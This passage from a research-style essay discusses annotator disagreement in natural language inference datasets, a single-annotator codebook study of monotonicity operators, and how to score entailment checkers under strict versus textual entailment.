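The prediction failed. Choi ran four more comparisons, which also gave small positive results, from 0.030 to 0.058. They reused the same items, so the seven results aren't independent. None of the confidence intervals reaches 0.10, so operators made little difference to agreement in either direction.

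The two studies probably conflict because Nie and colleagues kept only ChaosNLI items with a three-to-two majority or its equivalent, and a pattern among those items need not hold for the rest. The studies also measured agreement differently, one with 100 labels per item and the other with five. That difference is a less likely explanation, because a coarser measure would normally weaken an effect without reversing it. A direct test would need many labels per item on items not selected for disagreement.

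The second result doesn't show that people handle negation correctly, because they can agree on a wrong answer, and a sentence can contain "not" without the answer depending on it. In MED, where the answers do depend on such words, most of the crowd workers' pairs had at least one judgment out of three that conflicted with the monotonicity rules.

### What a written codebook changed

To check the program, Choi labeled 200 sentences by hand, at first without written instructions. Only 13.5 percent of the labels matched the program's. Choi had been judging which of the two sentences entailed the other, while the program looks for operators only in the second sentence. Choi then wrote a codebook defining the task and labeled 200 new sentences, and 87.5 percent of those labels matched.

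The improvement shows how much a precise question helps. But the 87.5 percent figure compares a program with one person, the study's only author and annotator, so it doesn't measure how well people agree with each other. Most of the sentences also had no operator, so many labels would have matched by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61.

In the first study, Choi labeled 60 sentences twice, at least three days apart. Chance-corrected agreement between the two rounds was 0.93 when Choi applied a fixed list of operators and 0.77 when Choi relied on broader linguistic judgment.

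Choi sorted the 25 remaining mismatches from the codebook round into rough groups. About ten came from gaps in the program's word list, such as the missing word "impossible". About five came from words or constructions with several uses, such as "little" in "a little girl". The other ten or so involved operators whose classification semanticists dispute, including "only" and "many". A codebook rule for labeling "only" would make annotators' answers consistent but wouldn't settle the dispute.

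### Scoring a checker when people disagree

Anyone who reports a checker's score should state whether the labels represent strict or textual entailment, because the same checker could do well on one set of labels and badly on the other. For example, inferring from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died is correct under textual entailment but not under strict entailment.

A codebook should settle the cases that come up repeatedly. It could specify whether "50 people" allows for more than 50, and whether annotators may assume that Paris is in France. It could also require a counterexample for every rewrite an annotator rejects, so others can check the reasoning. Two people should try the codebook independently before anyone labels a full test set.

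Researchers should also publish how many annotators chose each label. On the parachute item, no more than half of the annotators chose the same label, while on the headphones item 93 percent chose "neutral". Even a checker that always chose the most common label would match an average of only 71.5 percent of annotators on these two items. Scoring clear and divided items separately would show whether a checker's mismatches are mostly on items that divide people.

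Language models also agree with people less on ambiguous texts in other labeling tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that, in studies with fairly reliable human labels, the average agreement of 13 models with a human fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

The proportions don't explain why people disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that understanding the reasons is as important as predicting the proportions. The reason affects how a developer should respond to disagreement about a rewrite. If annotators overlooked a "not", the label needs correcting, but if they understood "many" differently, the rewrite needs clearer wording.

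Words that people interpret differently should have their own test set. Each item should state the intended meaning, such as whether "many" refers to a number or a proportion. A cautious checker would approve a rewrite only if it follows from every reasonable reading of the original claim.

### Whether strict logic needs annotators

One could object that strict entailment doesn't depend on votes. "A woman is listening to music" doesn't follow from her wearing headphones, even if all 100 annotators think it does. On this view, researchers should derive the labels from rules and treat any annotator who disagrees as mistaken.

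Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount a similar dispute that began soon after the first PASCAL contest. In 2005 Annie Zaenen and colleagues called for a more precise definition, with limits on background knowledge and a clear distinction between what a text entails and what it merely suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained people and capture the inferences they actually make.

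For rewrites that must preserve truth, the objection is right that a majority can't make an invalid inference valid. But whether an inference is valid depends on what the sentences mean. Two people can reason perfectly and still disagree about whether "He swatted the fly" entails "He hit the fly forcefully", because they use "swat" differently. Their disagreement is evidence that the word has more than one accepted meaning. Once researchers specify which meaning they intend, they can use the strict definition to label the inference.
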